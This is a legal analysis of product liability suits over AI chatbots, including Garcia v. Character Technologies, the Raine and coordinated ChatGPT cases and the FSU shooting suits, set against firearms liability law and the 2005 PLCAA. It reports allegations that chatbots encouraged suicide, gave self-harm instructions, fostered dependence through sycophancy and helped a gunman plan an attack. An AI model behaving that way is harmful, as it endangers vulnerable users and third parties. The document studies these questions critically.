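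The claim against Google relied on the rule about component suppliers. Character Technologies' founders had worked at Google on a chatbot called LaMDA. Google refused to release LaMDA in 2021, citing the company's safety and fairness policies. Conway said Google would not be a supplier if the founders had merely used similar technology that Google had already made public. But Garcia alleged that the model behind Character.AI was first built at Google and that the app could not have existed without Google's computing power. If so, Google might have supplied a part and substantially participated in integrating it into the app.

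Conway also let Garcia claim that Google had knowingly helped to distribute a defective product, partly because Google's employees had studied the dangers of its models. She emphasized that Google had tailored its services to Character Technologies' needs. A cloud company that rents computers to thousands of customers on standard terms would have a much better defense.

The parties settled before any court decided whether the app was defective or had caused Sewell's death. The ruling does not bind other courts. A post on Eric Goldman's blog, *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, warns that early victories like Garcia's may either give plaintiffs false hope or lead to enough lawsuits to destroy the AI industry. *Garcia* alone seems unlikely to destroy the industry, because later plaintiffs would still have to prove a defect and causation.

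### Sharkey's case for product liability

Sharkey wants courts to ask whether the reasons for product liability apply to AI, especially mass production and the risk of widespread harm, instead of whether software is tangible. Courts extended product liability when cars and mass-produced goods created new dangers, and she thinks they should do so again for AI.

On this view, the public version of ChatGPT is a product because its developer supplies the same underlying system to everyone. An agent trained on one law firm's documents to imitate that firm's work looks more like a service. Kuhl objected that people experience an adaptive platform in different ways. Sharkey can reply that the code is the same for everyone, which seems right for many of the features at issue. For example, the company designs a chatbot's memory feature once, even though the memory may store different private information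 for each user.

Sharkey also values lawsuits for the information they produce. Even after careful trials, a drug may turn out to have rare side effects once millions take it, and lawsuits give its manufacturer a reason to keep looking for them. She wants AI, like drugs, to face both safety checks before release and liability afterwards. She thinks liability matters even more until those checks exist.

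A manufacturer's duties can also continue after a sale. In *Air & Liquid Systems v. DeVries* (2019), the Supreme Court held that companies that supplied equipment without asbestos could have a duty to warn about asbestos parts added later. Sharkey argues by analogy that an AI developer cannot test a model once and then ignore what happens when people use it.

Publishers mass-produce books too, which weakens her argument. If the scale of possible harm were enough to make something a product, a bestselling diet book would be one. Courts would still need a way to protect ideas, so they would again have to draw the difficult distinction between content and design. As a fallback, she proposes that whichever company can prevent the harm most cheaply should pay for it. That rule is sensible for choosing between a developer and its supplier, but it does not settle how much protection speech should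 get.

Her case is stronger on safety. Polinsky and Shavell's doubts about product liability apply mainly to products that regulators and informed customers already keep safe. American regulators do not test chatbots before release, and a lonely user may not recognize that a chatbot is dangerous.

### The suits against OpenAI

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI on August 26, 2025, after their 16-year-old son Adam died by suicide. He had started using ChatGPT as a study aid in September 2024, according to Tyson & Mendes' *Raine v. OpenAI*. His parents allege that the chatbot encouraged him to harm himself and gave him instructions. They also allege it isolated him from his family, as Bloomberg Government reported in *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). In its answer to the complaint, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused Adam's death and said the chatbot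 had directed him more than 100 times to seek help.

More suits followed. On February 3, 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy of the San Francisco Superior Court ordered twelve of them coordinated as the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), proceeding number 5431. OpenAI supported coordination, while the Raines opposed it. The order paused challenges to the complaints until a coordinating judge took over. Judge Murphy did not decide whether ChatGPT is a product or harmed anyone.

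The request for coordination covered eight of the cases. Five concerned the deaths of people aged 16 to 48, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*. In the other three, the plaintiffs said ChatGPT had injured them. In all eight cases, the plaintiffs' lawyers made similar allegations about ChatGPT's design. They alleged that its memory for intimate details, its imitation of human empathy and its "heightened sycophancy" (its tendency to flatter users and agree with them) made people psychologically dependent on it.

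If the San Francisco court follows Kuhl, the plaintiffs will lose their strict liability claims but may keep their negligence claims. Her ruling does not bind that court, though the judge there may find it persuasive. A decision by California's Court of Appeal would carry more weight.

A separate federal case concerns Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. Adams's estate sued OpenAI in state court, while Emily Lyons, the representative of Soelberg's estate, sued in federal court over his suicide. OpenAI asked the federal judge, Richard Seeborg, to dismiss or pause Lyons's case because of the state one. He refused on April 13, 2026, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026).

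Soelberg's lawyers at Hagens Berman list the ruling as "Motion to Dismiss Denied", which is accurate but could mislead, because Seeborg decided only that the state case might not resolve the federal one. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* quotes his explanation that a chatbot could have contributed to one death without contributing to the other. A jury could therefore find OpenAI liable for the mother's death but not the son's, or the reverse.

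On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI. Florida had sued in June. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the eight states mainly accuse the company of making unfounded safety claims, especially to parents. The states say ChatGPT has encouraged suicide, violence and delusions, and that OpenAI collected children's data without proper consent. They also cite sycophancy as evidence that the company manipulates its users.

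The states' suits may avoid some of the families' difficulties. A state does not have to show that a chatbot is a product to prove that the company misled the public about safety, and it may not have to prove that the chatbot caused a particular death. But the state would have to show that specific statements were misleading, and a penalty paid to the state does not compensate a family.

Private plaintiffs filed four more cases in San Francisco on the same day, and their lawyers expect the cases to join the coordinated proceeding. One concerns the death of a 15-year-old, according to Tech Justice Law (2026), a group that represents many of the plaintiffs.

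### Whether excessive agreement is a design defect

A family might claim that a chatbot was defective because it agreed too readily with a suicidal user. In California, the family could first try the consumer-expectations test. Parents who let a child use a homework helper do not expect it to encourage suicide, and jurors can understand that without an engineer's testimony. The test is harder to apply to agreement in general, because many people want encouragement from a chatbot and jurors have no obvious way to decide how much is too much.

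Under the risk-utility test, the family would compare the chatbot with a safer alternative. One alternative is a model trained to challenge false or dangerous beliefs in every conversation. Another is a narrower change that detects signs of suicidal thinking, stops any role-play and directs the user to human help. The narrower change would probably be easier to defend because it would not affect ordinary conversations.

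OpenAI would find it hard to argue that making a chatbot less agreeable is impossible. In April 2025, it withdrew an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, within days of release because the update made the model too flattering. The withdrawal does not show that the version left in use was defective, or that a less agreeable one would have prevented a death.

The cost of a safer design includes both engineering and any loss in the product's value to users. In a hypothetical case, 50 million people use a chatbot. A version that challenges them more often would cost $20 million to develop and, because it is less pleasant, would be worth $1 a year less to each user. Its total cost in the first year would be $70 million. The court values each death prevented at $10 million. If the change would prevent ten deaths that year, its benefit is $100 million, and the chatbot is defective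 without it. If it would prevent only five, the benefit is $50 million, and the original design passes the test.

The result depends on a number that may be very hard to estimate. A stricter model might also cause harm, for example if a distressed person stops using it and talks to nobody instead. A court should be skeptical if the company tries to count the revenue it would lose from people spending less time with the chatbot, since revenue from compulsive use does not benefit the user.

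Whether ChatGPT counts as a product could matter a great deal here. Under *Barker*, OpenAI would have to justify the design once the family had shown that the design caused the death, whereas in a negligence case the family would have to prove carelessness. *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974) also held that California's ban on using later safety improvements as evidence does not apply to strict liability claims. If ChatGPT is not a product, the family might be unable to show the jury any later change OpenAI made to make it less agreeable.

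Causation is probably the hardest part to prove. The family must show that, more likely than not, the person would have lived if the chatbot had been less agreeable. They have an advantage over Gladys Escola, whose broken bottle was thrown away, because the chat logs may record the whole conversation, including any replies after which the user's plans became more definite.

An expert could also feed the user's messages into the safer version and compare its answers with the original ones. The test would need to be repeated many times, because a chatbot can give different answers to the same message. Once an answer differs from the original, the real person might have written something else in reply, so the rest of the recorded conversation becomes less useful. The test can therefore show what a safer chatbot would probably have said, but not what the person would have done.

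OpenAI could point to earlier suicidal thoughts, illness or trouble at home. An existing illness would not automatically defeat the claim, because the chatbot need not be the only cause. But the family would lose under the traditional rule if the person would probably have died anyway. Evidence that sycophancy increases the risk of suicide among users generally would help the family, but it would not prove that sycophancy caused this particular death.

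Plaintiffs who survived may have to show physical injury. In a social media case, a federal court in New York dismissed addiction claims because the state's product liability law requires such injury, according to Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*. Someone whose chatbot encouraged delusions but caused no physical harm could lose there for the same reason.

### Free speech and Section 230

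In *Garcia*, Character Technologies argued that its characters' replies were speech, which its users had a First Amendment right to receive. Conway noted that a chatbot has no such rights of its own and let the company rely on its users' rights, but she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the replies were speech. The company had compared its characters to video games and social media without explaining why words produced by a language model express anything. Conway cited Justice Amy Coney Barrett's question whether a human is still making an expressive choice when a company hands a decision to such a model.

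She did not rule that chatbots' replies fall outside the First Amendment, and a better-argued defense might succeed. People design and train chatbots partly to control what the chatbots say, which is a kind of expressive choice. Readers also have an interest in receiving information even if no human wrote it. OpenAI has raised a free speech defense in a suit over a mass shooting, where a victim's widow argues that the First Amendment cannot protect the company, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

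Even if the replies are speech, some claims could survive. In *McCollum v. CBS* (1988), a California appeals court rejected a suit that blamed a song for a suicide, because the musician had not meant the song to cause listeners' imminent deaths. But in *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), the state's Supreme Court held a radio station liable for a fatal crash after it offered prizes to listeners who raced to find a disc jockey. A chatbot resembles the song in that nobody at the company intended the death, but unlike a song, it replies to one person and can take account of what that person has just said.

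The defense should be weakest against a claim about missing age checks, which have little to do with any message. It is stronger against a claim about sycophancy, because holding a company liable when its chatbot agrees with someone comes close to penalizing an opinion, unless the plaintiff focuses on how the chatbot responds to signs of danger.

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 protects online services from liability by barring courts from treating them as the publisher of information that someone else provided. If one Facebook user defames another, for example, the victim generally cannot sue Facebook for publishing the post. The protection does not cover information that a company creates itself, and the usual argument against applying it to chatbots is that the company's own system generates the replies.

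OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate hearing in 2023, "I don't think Section 230 is even the right framework," according to Semafor. His remark does not prevent OpenAI from raising Section 230 as a defense. A Daily Journal article says the defense does not apply to AI companies in wrongful death cases. That is probably right for most conversations, but *Garcia* did not decide the question.

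Companies have a better argument that a chatbot's output is someone else's information when the chatbot repeats a web page word for word, or when another user supplied the harmful material. Character.AI, for instance, let users create characters by writing a name and a description. But Garcia alleged that even these characters relied mainly on the company's own programming and training data. If so, it would be difficult to treat their replies as someone else's information.

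Plaintiffs can also argue that their claims concern design rather than publication. Kuhl accepted a version of this argument when she let the negligence claims against social media companies proceed. Plaintiffs may need it less in chatbot cases, because a developer that calls a reply its own protected speech will struggle to argue that someone else provided it.

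## Firearms: products that injure when they work as designed

Someone who sues over the design of a saw or a chatbot has to show that the design was defective. After a shooting, that is usually impossible, because most gunshot wounds come from a working gun that somebody chose to fire. A pistol that fires when dropped, however, is defective.

The tests for defective design offer victims little help. Consumers expect guns to be lethal, so most claims fail the consumer-expectations test. The risk-utility test requires a safer version of the same product, and a gun that cannot kill is a different product. A lock that only the owner can release might count as a safer version, but it would not stop the owner from shooting someone. The shooter's decision also makes proximate cause harder to prove, especially if the gun passed through a distributor, a dealer, a buyer and a thief before the crime.

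### The suits before 2005

In 1981 a robber shot Olen Kelley, a Maryland grocery store worker, with a cheap revolver. Kelley sued R.G. Industries, which had assembled and sold the revolver. In *Kelley v. R.G. Industries* (1985), Maryland's highest court held that selling handguns was not an abnormally dangerous activity and that the revolver was not defective, because it had worked as intended.

The court then made a new rule for "Saturday night specials", which are small, cheap, inaccurate handguns. It reasoned that these guns were nearly useless for sport or self-defense and appealed mainly to criminals, so their manufacturers and sellers would be strictly liable to innocent people whom criminals shot with them. Three years later, in 1988, Maryland's legislature abolished the rule and set up a board to decide which handguns shops could sell, and voters approved the change in a referendum.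 Courts elsewhere declined to follow *Kelley*. Courts usually leave it to legislatures to decide whether a whole category of product does more harm than good.

In the 1990s, plaintiffs began suing gun companies over how they sold their guns. Appeals courts rejected these negligence claims even when juries had accepted them (Feldman, 2024, *What It Takes to Write Statutes that Hold the Firearms Industry Accountable*). In *Hamilton v. Beretta* (2001), the plaintiffs argued that manufacturers had carelessly supplied more guns to states with weak gun laws than lawful buyers there wanted, and that traffickers took the surplus to New York. A jury found 15 of 25 manufacturers negligent and awarded about $4 million to one survivor and his mother. New York's highest court held that the manufacturers owed these victims no duty of care, because they had no control over the criminals and the plaintiffs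 had not shown which dealers were supplying the illegal market. The court suggested that a manufacturer might owe such a duty if it knew that a particular distributor was supplying that market.

Cities sued the gun industry for public nuisance, the claim California now makes against OpenAI. In 1998, Chicago sued 22 manufacturers, 12 gun stores and 4 distributors over the cost of gun violence to its police, fire department and hospitals. New Orleans sued over design, arguing that manufacturers could have made guns that only their registered owners could fire. *The Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act* (Congressional Research Service, 2025) describes both suits and the many similar ones that followed. The Illinois Supreme Court rejected Chicago's claim in 2004 because the same theory would apply to an "endless list" of manufacturers and shops, in a passage quoted by Turley (2026), in *Lock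 and [Re-]Loaded*. But the highest courts of Ohio and Indiana had let similar suits by Cincinnati and Gary go forward.

The gun industry was winning most, but not all, of its cases when it asked Congress for protection. Supporters of federal protection feared that a single successful suit could destroy the industry. Senator Jack Reed, an opponent, replied that only 57 of the 10 million tort suits filed between 1993 and 2003 had involved the industry.

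### What the 2005 Act bars and allows

Congress passed the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act in October 2005. With six exceptions, the act bars people, cities and states from suing manufacturers or sellers of guns, ammunition or their parts over harm "resulting from the criminal or unlawful misuse" of the product. The ban covers suits for court orders and penalties as well as damages, and it ended cases already pending.

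- Criminal transfer: a victim can sue someone convicted of transferring a gun while knowing that the recipient would use it in a violent or drug-trafficking crime.
- Negligent entrustment and negligence per se: a victim can sue a seller who supplied a gun to someone likely to misuse it, or whose breach of a safety law counts as negligence in itself.
- Knowing violation: a victim can sue a manufacturer or seller that knowingly broke a statute "applicable to the sale or marketing of the product", but only if breaking it proximately caused the victim's injury. Lawyers call this the predicate exception, because the suit needs an underlying, or predicate, violation.
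- Contract: a buyer can sue over a broken contract or warranty.
- Defect: a victim can sue over injuries that result directly from a defect in design or manufacture, when the user handled the gun as intended or in a reasonably foreseeable way.
- Federal enforcement: the US attorney general can enforce the federal gun laws.

The defect exception does not apply when someone fires the gun by a deliberate act that is also a crime, because the Act treats that act as the sole proximate cause. In *Adames v. Sheahan* (2009), a 13-year-old boy in Illinois found his father's service pistol and took out the magazine. He thought this had unloaded the gun, but a round was still in the chamber, and he shot and killed his friend Josh Adames. Josh's parents argued that the pistol should have had a mechanism to stop it from firing without its magazine. The Illinois Supreme Court held that the Act barred their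 claim, because the boy had meant to pull the trigger and a juvenile court had found that he committed involuntary manslaughter. Under ordinary product law, a jury might well have decided that the boy's mistake was foreseeable.

In October 2026 a judge ruled that the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act (PLCAA) does not cover ammunition magazines, according to *Judge Rules Magazines Not Covered Under PLCAA* (Knighton, 2026).

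### Dealers who ignore warning signs

On June 25, 2012, a mother in Missouri phoned a gun shop and begged the manager not to sell a gun to her severely mentally ill daughter. The shop sold the daughter one anyway, and she killed her father with it. Everytown Law's *Firearms Litigation* (2026), a guide for lawyers who sue the gun industry, uses the mother's case to illustrate negligent entrustment. To prove negligent entrustment, the plaintiff must show that the seller knew, or reasonably should have known, that the buyer was likely to use the gun in a way that created an unreasonable risk of injury, and that the buyer then did so. In *Delana v. CED Sales* (2016), the Missouri Supreme Court let the mother pursue this claim.

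Few sellers get a warning as clear as that phone call, but a buyer may be drunk, behave erratically or hint at a plan to hurt someone. In January 2026 a federal jury in Maryland returned a $10.5 million verdict against Walmart over its sale of a gun to an employee who allegedly showed obvious signs of mental illness.

The exception rarely helps against a manufacturer, which usually sells to a distributor and never meets the person who fires the gun. It is also hard to apply to guns that change hands later, because the buyer must be the one who misuses the gun.

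### The predicate exception and Sandy Hook

The easiest cases under the predicate exception involve false paperwork. A straw purchaser buys a gun for someone else, often a person who cannot legally own one, and signs a federal form claiming to be the real buyer. A dealer who knows the form is false breaks federal law by completing the sale. In *Williams v. Beemiller* (2012), a trafficker had allegedly bought 87 handguns from an Ohio dealer in one transaction, and someone used one of them to shoot a student in 2003. A New York appeals court held that the Act did not bar the student's suit. In 2015, two Wisconsin police officers won a verdict against Badger Guns, which had sold a gun to an obvious straw purchaser. They then settled for $1 million.

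Courts have had to decide whether a law that doesn't mention guns can be "applicable" to selling them. In *City of New York v. Beretta* (2008), the city relied on a general criminal nuisance law, and a federal appeals court held that it did not qualify. The court said the exception covers statutes that expressly regulate firearms, that courts have applied to gun sales, or that clearly implicate the purchase and sale of guns. In *Ileto v. Glock* (2009), another federal appeals court held that a state cannot bring back ordinary negligence and nuisance claims just by writing them into its civil code.

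In December 2012 a gunman killed twenty children and six adults with a Bushmaster rifle at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut. In *Soto v. Bushmaster* (2019), victims' families relied on the Connecticut Unfair Trade Practices Act, a consumer-protection law that covers all kinds of businesses. They alleged that advertisements promoted the rifle for "waging war and killing human beings". The gunman had dreamed as a child of joining the army, and the families said the advertising led him to choose the Bushmaster from the guns available to him.

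Connecticut's Supreme Court voted four to three to let this claim proceed. It read "applicable" to mean capable of being applied, and reasoned that because no statutes specifically about gun advertising existed in 2005, Congress must have had general consumer laws in mind when it mentioned marketing. This is a good argument about one word in the Act, but the dissenters also reasonably worried that such general statutes could allow most of the suits Congress wanted to stop. The court rejected the families' negligent-entrustment claim because the gunman's mother had bought the rifle and nobody in the chain of sale had reason to think she would misuse it.

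At trial, the families would still have had to prove that the advertising influenced the gunman, which would have been difficult because he was dead. Remington, Bushmaster's parent company, went bankrupt in 2018 and again in 2020, and its insurers settled the case for $73 million in 2022, before it reached a jury. The settlement shows that the insurers took the claim seriously, but not that the advertising influenced the gunman.

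### Mexico's suit against the manufacturers

Mexico's government estimates that smugglers bring in 200,000 guns from the United States each year. In 2021 it sued seven American manufacturers and a distributor over the resulting violence. It argued that the companies had aided and abetted dealers who illegally sold guns to traffickers, and that this violated federal gun law and so satisfied the predicate exception.

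The Supreme Court unanimously rejected Mexico's claim in *Smith & Wesson v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025). Justice Elena Kagan's opinion, which The Volokh Conspiracy's *S. Ct. Unanimously Rejects Mexico's Lawsuit Against Smith & Wesson* (2025) reproduces at length, compares two earlier cases. In 1943 the Court upheld the conviction of a mail-order pharmacy, Direct Sales, for supplying morphine to a small-town doctor who distributed it illegally. An average physician needed no more than 400 quarter-grain tablets a year, while this doctor bought 5,000 to 6,000 half-grain tablets a month. The pharmacy gave him special discounts and pressed him to buy more, although federal officials had warned it that lawbreaking doctors were buying from it. In 2023 the Court rejected a suit against Twitter and other social media companies over an ISIS attack. The companies had treated ISIS's supporters like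 any other users and at most "stood back and watched".

Kagan thought the gun manufacturers were more like Twitter. Mexico had not identified any illegal sale or named any rogue dealer. The manufacturers sold to independent distributors, not directly to dealers, and Mexico did not allege that rogue dealers got better terms. Guns with Spanish names might appeal to cartels, but also to millions of law-abiding Hispanic Americans. Kagan accepted that the manufacturers knew some dealers were supplying traffickers and could have done more to stop them. But failing to stop someone else's crime is rarely enough for aiding and abetting. This also matters to an AI company whose chatbot a gunman has consulted.

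Turley reads the decision as limiting the whole predicate exception to companies that took part in a violation and wanted it to succeed. This reading seems too broad, because Kagan was describing when a company is liable as an accomplice to someone else's violation, not when it breaks a law on advertising or record-keeping itself. The Court also did not decide which laws count under the exception.

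In a separate opinion, Justice Clarence Thomas suggested that a plaintiff might need an earlier court finding that the company had broken the law, which would make the exception very hard to use. In another, Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson emphasized that Congress wanted state and federal legislatures to decide the industry's duties. Her view gives some support to states that have passed new laws for gun companies.

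### State laws written to fit the exception

New York passed the first of these laws in 2021. According to Giffords, a gun-control organization, ten more states had followed by July 2026: California, Colorado, Connecticut, Delaware, Hawaii, Illinois, Maryland, New Jersey, Virginia and Washington. The laws generally require gun companies to use "reasonable controls", such as screening buyers and securing their stock against theft. All of them let the state's attorney general sue, and many let victims sue too.

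The industry's best argument is that a duty to be reasonable is the same as a duty not to be negligent, and that if Congress barred negligence suits, a state should not be able to restore them by putting the word "firearm" in a statute. *Ileto* gives this argument some support. The states can answer that their laws expressly regulate gun sales, which is the clearest category in *City of New York v. Beretta*, and that plaintiffs must still prove a *knowing* violation. That could be difficult if the company did not know what a court would later consider reasonable. Laws that list specific precautions would be easier to obey and to defend.

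New York's law has survived so far. A federal appeals court upheld it in 2025, and on June 15, 2026, the Supreme Court declined to hear the industry's appeal. *Supreme Court Rebuffs Challenge to New York Law Allowing Suits* (Stemple, 2026) reports that Judge Dennis Jacobs agreed with the result but complained that "a mob of public and private actors" could enforce the law. *The Supreme Court's Cert Denial in NSSF v. James Paves the Way* (Boies Schiller Flexner) explains that because the industry challenged the law before any particular use of it, the industry had to show that the law had no valid applications. A company could still argue that the federal Act bars a specific suit under New York's law. The state has already used the law against distributors that allegedly sold tens of thousands of unfinished gun parts, which buyers could turn into untraceable weapons.

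New Jersey's law faces a second challenge from the National Shooting Sports Foundation, the industry's trade association. A court dismissed the first as premature because the state had not yet enforced the law. New Jersey then sued Glock, alleging that the company was responsible for crimes committed with pistols that criminals had converted into machine guns. A lower court said the association could not interfere with that case. In September 2026 a federal appeals court called this a "Catch-22" and let the challenge proceed, according to The Shooting Wire's *Third Circuit Allows NSSF Challenge to N.J.'s 'Reasonable Controls' Law* (2026). It did not decide whether the law is valid. If it later rules against New Jersey, the two appeals courts will disagree and the Supreme Court will have a stronger reason to hear the case.

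Congress could also settle the matter. In June 2026, Senator John Cornyn and 15 other Republicans introduced a bill to strengthen the industry's federal protection from lawsuits. A draft of the bill, the *Stopping Harmful and Outrageous Torts Act* (2026), would limit the predicate exception to laws that impose "specific and concrete obligations" on the industry, and exclude claims based on nuisance or negligence. It would also protect makers of magazines, override the new state laws and bar suits by foreign governments.

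Many other states have their own laws protecting the industry. Giffords counts 32 that give it immunity or stop cities from suing it. Under a since-repealed Colorado law, the parents of a woman killed in the 2012 Aurora cinema shooting had to pay more than $200,000 toward the legal costs of companies that had sold the gunman ammunition and equipment. The parents had sued only for an order requiring the companies to screen their customers better, not for money.

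### No federal safety regulator for guns

The Consumer Product Safety Commission sets safety standards for thousands of household products and can order recalls, but Congress does not let it regulate firearms. The Consumer Product Safety Act of 1972 excludes firearms and ammunition from its definition of "consumer product." After activists petitioned the commission to ban handgun bullets as a hazardous substance, Congress in 1976 also barred it from restricting the manufacture or sale of firearms or ammunition. The commission can act against BB guns, however, and in 2001 it tried to force a recall of two Daisy models.

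The federal Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives licenses dealers and inspects their records, but does not set general safety standards for the design of American-made guns. Shavell's comparison of liability and regulation suggests that each can make up for gaps in the other, but Congress has weakened both for gun design. A manufacturer that leaves out an inexpensive safety device faces little risk of federal regulatory action, and the Act bars many of the lawsuits that might have persuaded it to add one.

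### What gun owners owe

The 2005 Act protects companies in the gun business, so ordinary negligence law still applies to most private owners. Everytown Law's *VI. Negligent Entrustment Exception* defines negligent entrustment in general terms that cover owners as well as shops. Someone who lends a hunting rifle to a friend who is drunk and threatening his wife could be liable if the friend shoots her. Lending the rifle to a sober, experienced hunter would normally create no liability, even if the hunter later committed a crime with it.

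Storage cases are more complicated because the owner has not handed the gun to anyone. In *Jupin v. Kask* (2006), a man with a history of violence took a gun from his father's collection and shot a police officer with it. The father kept the guns in a house owned by his partner, who had given the son free access to it. The highest court in Massachusetts held that the partner owed a duty to make sure the guns were properly secured. Roughly half the states also have safe-storage laws, many of which apply only when a child might get hold of the gun. Violating one can help a victim prove negligence. Connecticut makes an owner strictly liable if a child injures someone with a gun that the owner failed to secure.

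The 2005 Act also gives handgun owners a narrow immunity. It requires licensed dealers to supply a lock or similar device with most handguns they sell, and an owner who uses one is generally immune if someone takes the locked gun without permission and commits a crime with it. Manufacturers, by contrast, do not have to take any particular precaution to get their immunity.

Owners often have far less money than companies. Some of the Sandy Hook families also sued the estate of the gunman's mother, whom he had killed before going to the school. They settled in 2015 for $1.5 million from her homeowner's insurance, about a fiftieth of what Remington's insurers later paid.

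### Whether the Act states the ordinary rule or grants a privilege

Supporters of the Act say it restates what the law has always been. They compare gun makers to Ford, which a robbery victim cannot sue because the robber escaped in one of its cars. The trade association argued in a filing quoted by Bearing Arms' *Second Circuit Tees Up Another 2A Case for SCOTUS* (2025) that the Act blocks suits that are "without foundation in hundreds of years of the common law". Supporters also object to cities using lawsuits to impose gun controls that legislatures have refused to pass. They add that damages would raise prices for millions of lawful buyers, who have a constitutional right to own guns and had no part in the crimes.

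Opponents reply that ordinary law often holds several people responsible for the same injury. Senator Dianne Feinstein argued in 2005 that companies can usually be liable for their own negligence even if someone else is liable too, and that no other industry had such an immunity. Feldman points out that courts have allowed claims against opioid companies for supplying an illegal market. There is also an economic argument, because guns used in crime mostly hurt strangers, and even Polinsky and Shavell think the case for liability is stronger for products that hurt strangers.

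Supporters are mostly right about manufacturers that lawfully sell guns without defects. Courts in New York and Illinois had rejected claims against such manufacturers before the Act passed. Feinstein also exaggerated, since makers of small aircraft already had narrower protection from liability for their older planes.

But the Act goes well beyond the ordinary rule in other cases. It ended nuisance claims that some state courts had accepted, and in *Adames* it made one of several possible causes count as the only one. Earlier versions of the bill would have allowed suits when a company's gross negligence or recklessness was a proximate cause of an injury, but Congress left that provision out of the final Act. A reckless company can therefore escape liability unless the victim's claim fits one of the six exceptions.

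Supporters can answer that even hopeless suits are expensive to defend, and a small manufacturer might not survive being sued by dozens of cities at once. That is a good reason to let judges dismiss weak cases quickly, but a much weaker reason to protect a company from a victim who can prove the company was reckless.

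## AI used to plan violence, and proposals to shield developers

On April 17, 2025, a gunman killed two people and wounded several others at Florida State University. The student accused of the attack, who allegedly discussed violence with ChatGPT beforehand, has pleaded not guilty to murder. OpenAI faces several lawsuits over the shooting. The 2005 Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act would block most such suits against the companies that made or sold the guns. AI developers have no comparable protection, though a bill in Illinois would give them some protection from liability for very large disasters.

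### The Florida State University suits

Vandana Joshi, whose husband Tiru Chabba died in the shooting, sued OpenAI in federal court in May 2026. Elizabeth Mall, who was wounded, sued in July. Reese Gourley, a student who was shot, filed a third suit in August seeking compensation and punitive damages, according to *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack* (Sutton, 2026).

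In *Joshi v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), Joshi alleges that ChatGPT answered the student's questions about weapons and the campus for months. She says the conversations, taken together, would have led "any thinking human" to conclude that he was planning to hurt people. She argues that either ChatGPT failed to connect the conversations or OpenAI never designed it to recognize such a threat. She lists several safer designs, including software that detects a user's intent and automatic referral of dangerous conversations to human reviewers.

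Mall makes similar claims in *Mall v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), but also sues Sam Altman personally. She emphasizes features that OpenAI's engineers can adjust, such as ChatGPT's memory and its tendency to agree with users. She also quotes OpenAI's statement that a small team reviews the conversations of users who are planning to harm others, can ban their accounts, and may tell the police about an imminent threat of serious physical harm. OpenAI published that statement in August 2025, four months after the shooting, so Mall would have to show what kind of review existed in April.

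OpenAI denies wrongdoing. Its spokesman said ChatGPT gave factual answers available in many public sources and did not encourage anything illegal (Martin 2026, *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting*). In September 2026 the company asked the court to dismiss one of the suits, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). In October it asked the court to dismiss three suits, arguing that it is not liable for a third party's criminal use of factual information and that ChatGPT is not a product, much less a defective one (Law360, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*).

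The plaintiffs answer that ChatGPT is a mass-market product and that its replies are OpenAI's own work rather than third-party information protected by Section 230. Joshi also disputes OpenAI's free-speech defense. The court does not appear to have ruled on the motions yet.

The negligence claims could continue even if the court rules that ChatGPT is not a product. Martin notes that social media companies won the same argument in Los Angeles, but a jury there still found Meta and YouTube liable for harm to children in March 2026.

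Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, has opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI over the shooting. In June he also filed a civil suit accusing OpenAI and Altman of putting profits ahead of safety (Ars Technica, *Florida sues OpenAI, Sam Altman after multiple ChatGPT-linked murders*, 2026). A federal judge returned the suit to state court in September (Dickerson, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*, 2026). Later that month Uthmeier requested an emergency order to stop OpenAI from developing models (Bonifacic, *Florida AG requests emergency order to stop OpenAI model development*, 2026). Such an order would go much further than requiring the safer designs that Joshi and Mall describe.

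Mall quotes Uthmeier's remark that ChatGPT would face murder charges if it were a person, and argues that the remark supports punitive damages. The argument is weak because punitive damages depend on what people at OpenAI knew and did.

### Whether OpenAI could have prevented the shooting

The plaintiffs blame OpenAI both for what ChatGPT told the gunman and for its failure to alert anyone.

A duty of care over ChatGPT's answers is easier to argue, since OpenAI's own system wrote them. The ruling in *Garcia* also supports such a duty under Florida law. Causation is harder to prove, because if the gunman could have found the same facts with a web search, a refusal might only have delayed him by a few minutes. Mall alleges that he would have been "wholly incapable" of preparing without ChatGPT, which seems hard to believe if the information was as widely available as OpenAI says. Her claim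 would be stronger if the logs showed that ChatGPT had encouraged him or helped him turn a vague idea into a plan, because a search engine would not have done that.

The plaintiffs also claim that OpenAI failed to alert anyone. A call to the police might well have prevented the shooting, but people generally have no duty to stop someone else's crime, so the plaintiffs need a reason to treat OpenAI differently from a bystander.

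In *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots*, Ayanian expects the negligence claims in earlier ChatGPT cases to depend mainly on causation. That seems right for the claims about ChatGPT's answers, but the claim about alerting the police will probably depend mainly on whether there was a duty to do so.

Both complaints also allege that OpenAI failed to warn the public that ChatGPT could assist violent users. This is probably their weakest claim, because a warning label would not have deterred someone who wanted that assistance, and the victims were not using ChatGPT.

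### Chatbots compared with guns

The case for liability is stronger against AI companies than against gun companies. A gun manufacturer never meets the person who fires its gun, and a dealer may see the buyer for half an hour, while a chatbot can exchange messages with a user for months. The chatbot's developer can store the conversation, program the chatbot to refuse requests, and close the account at any time.

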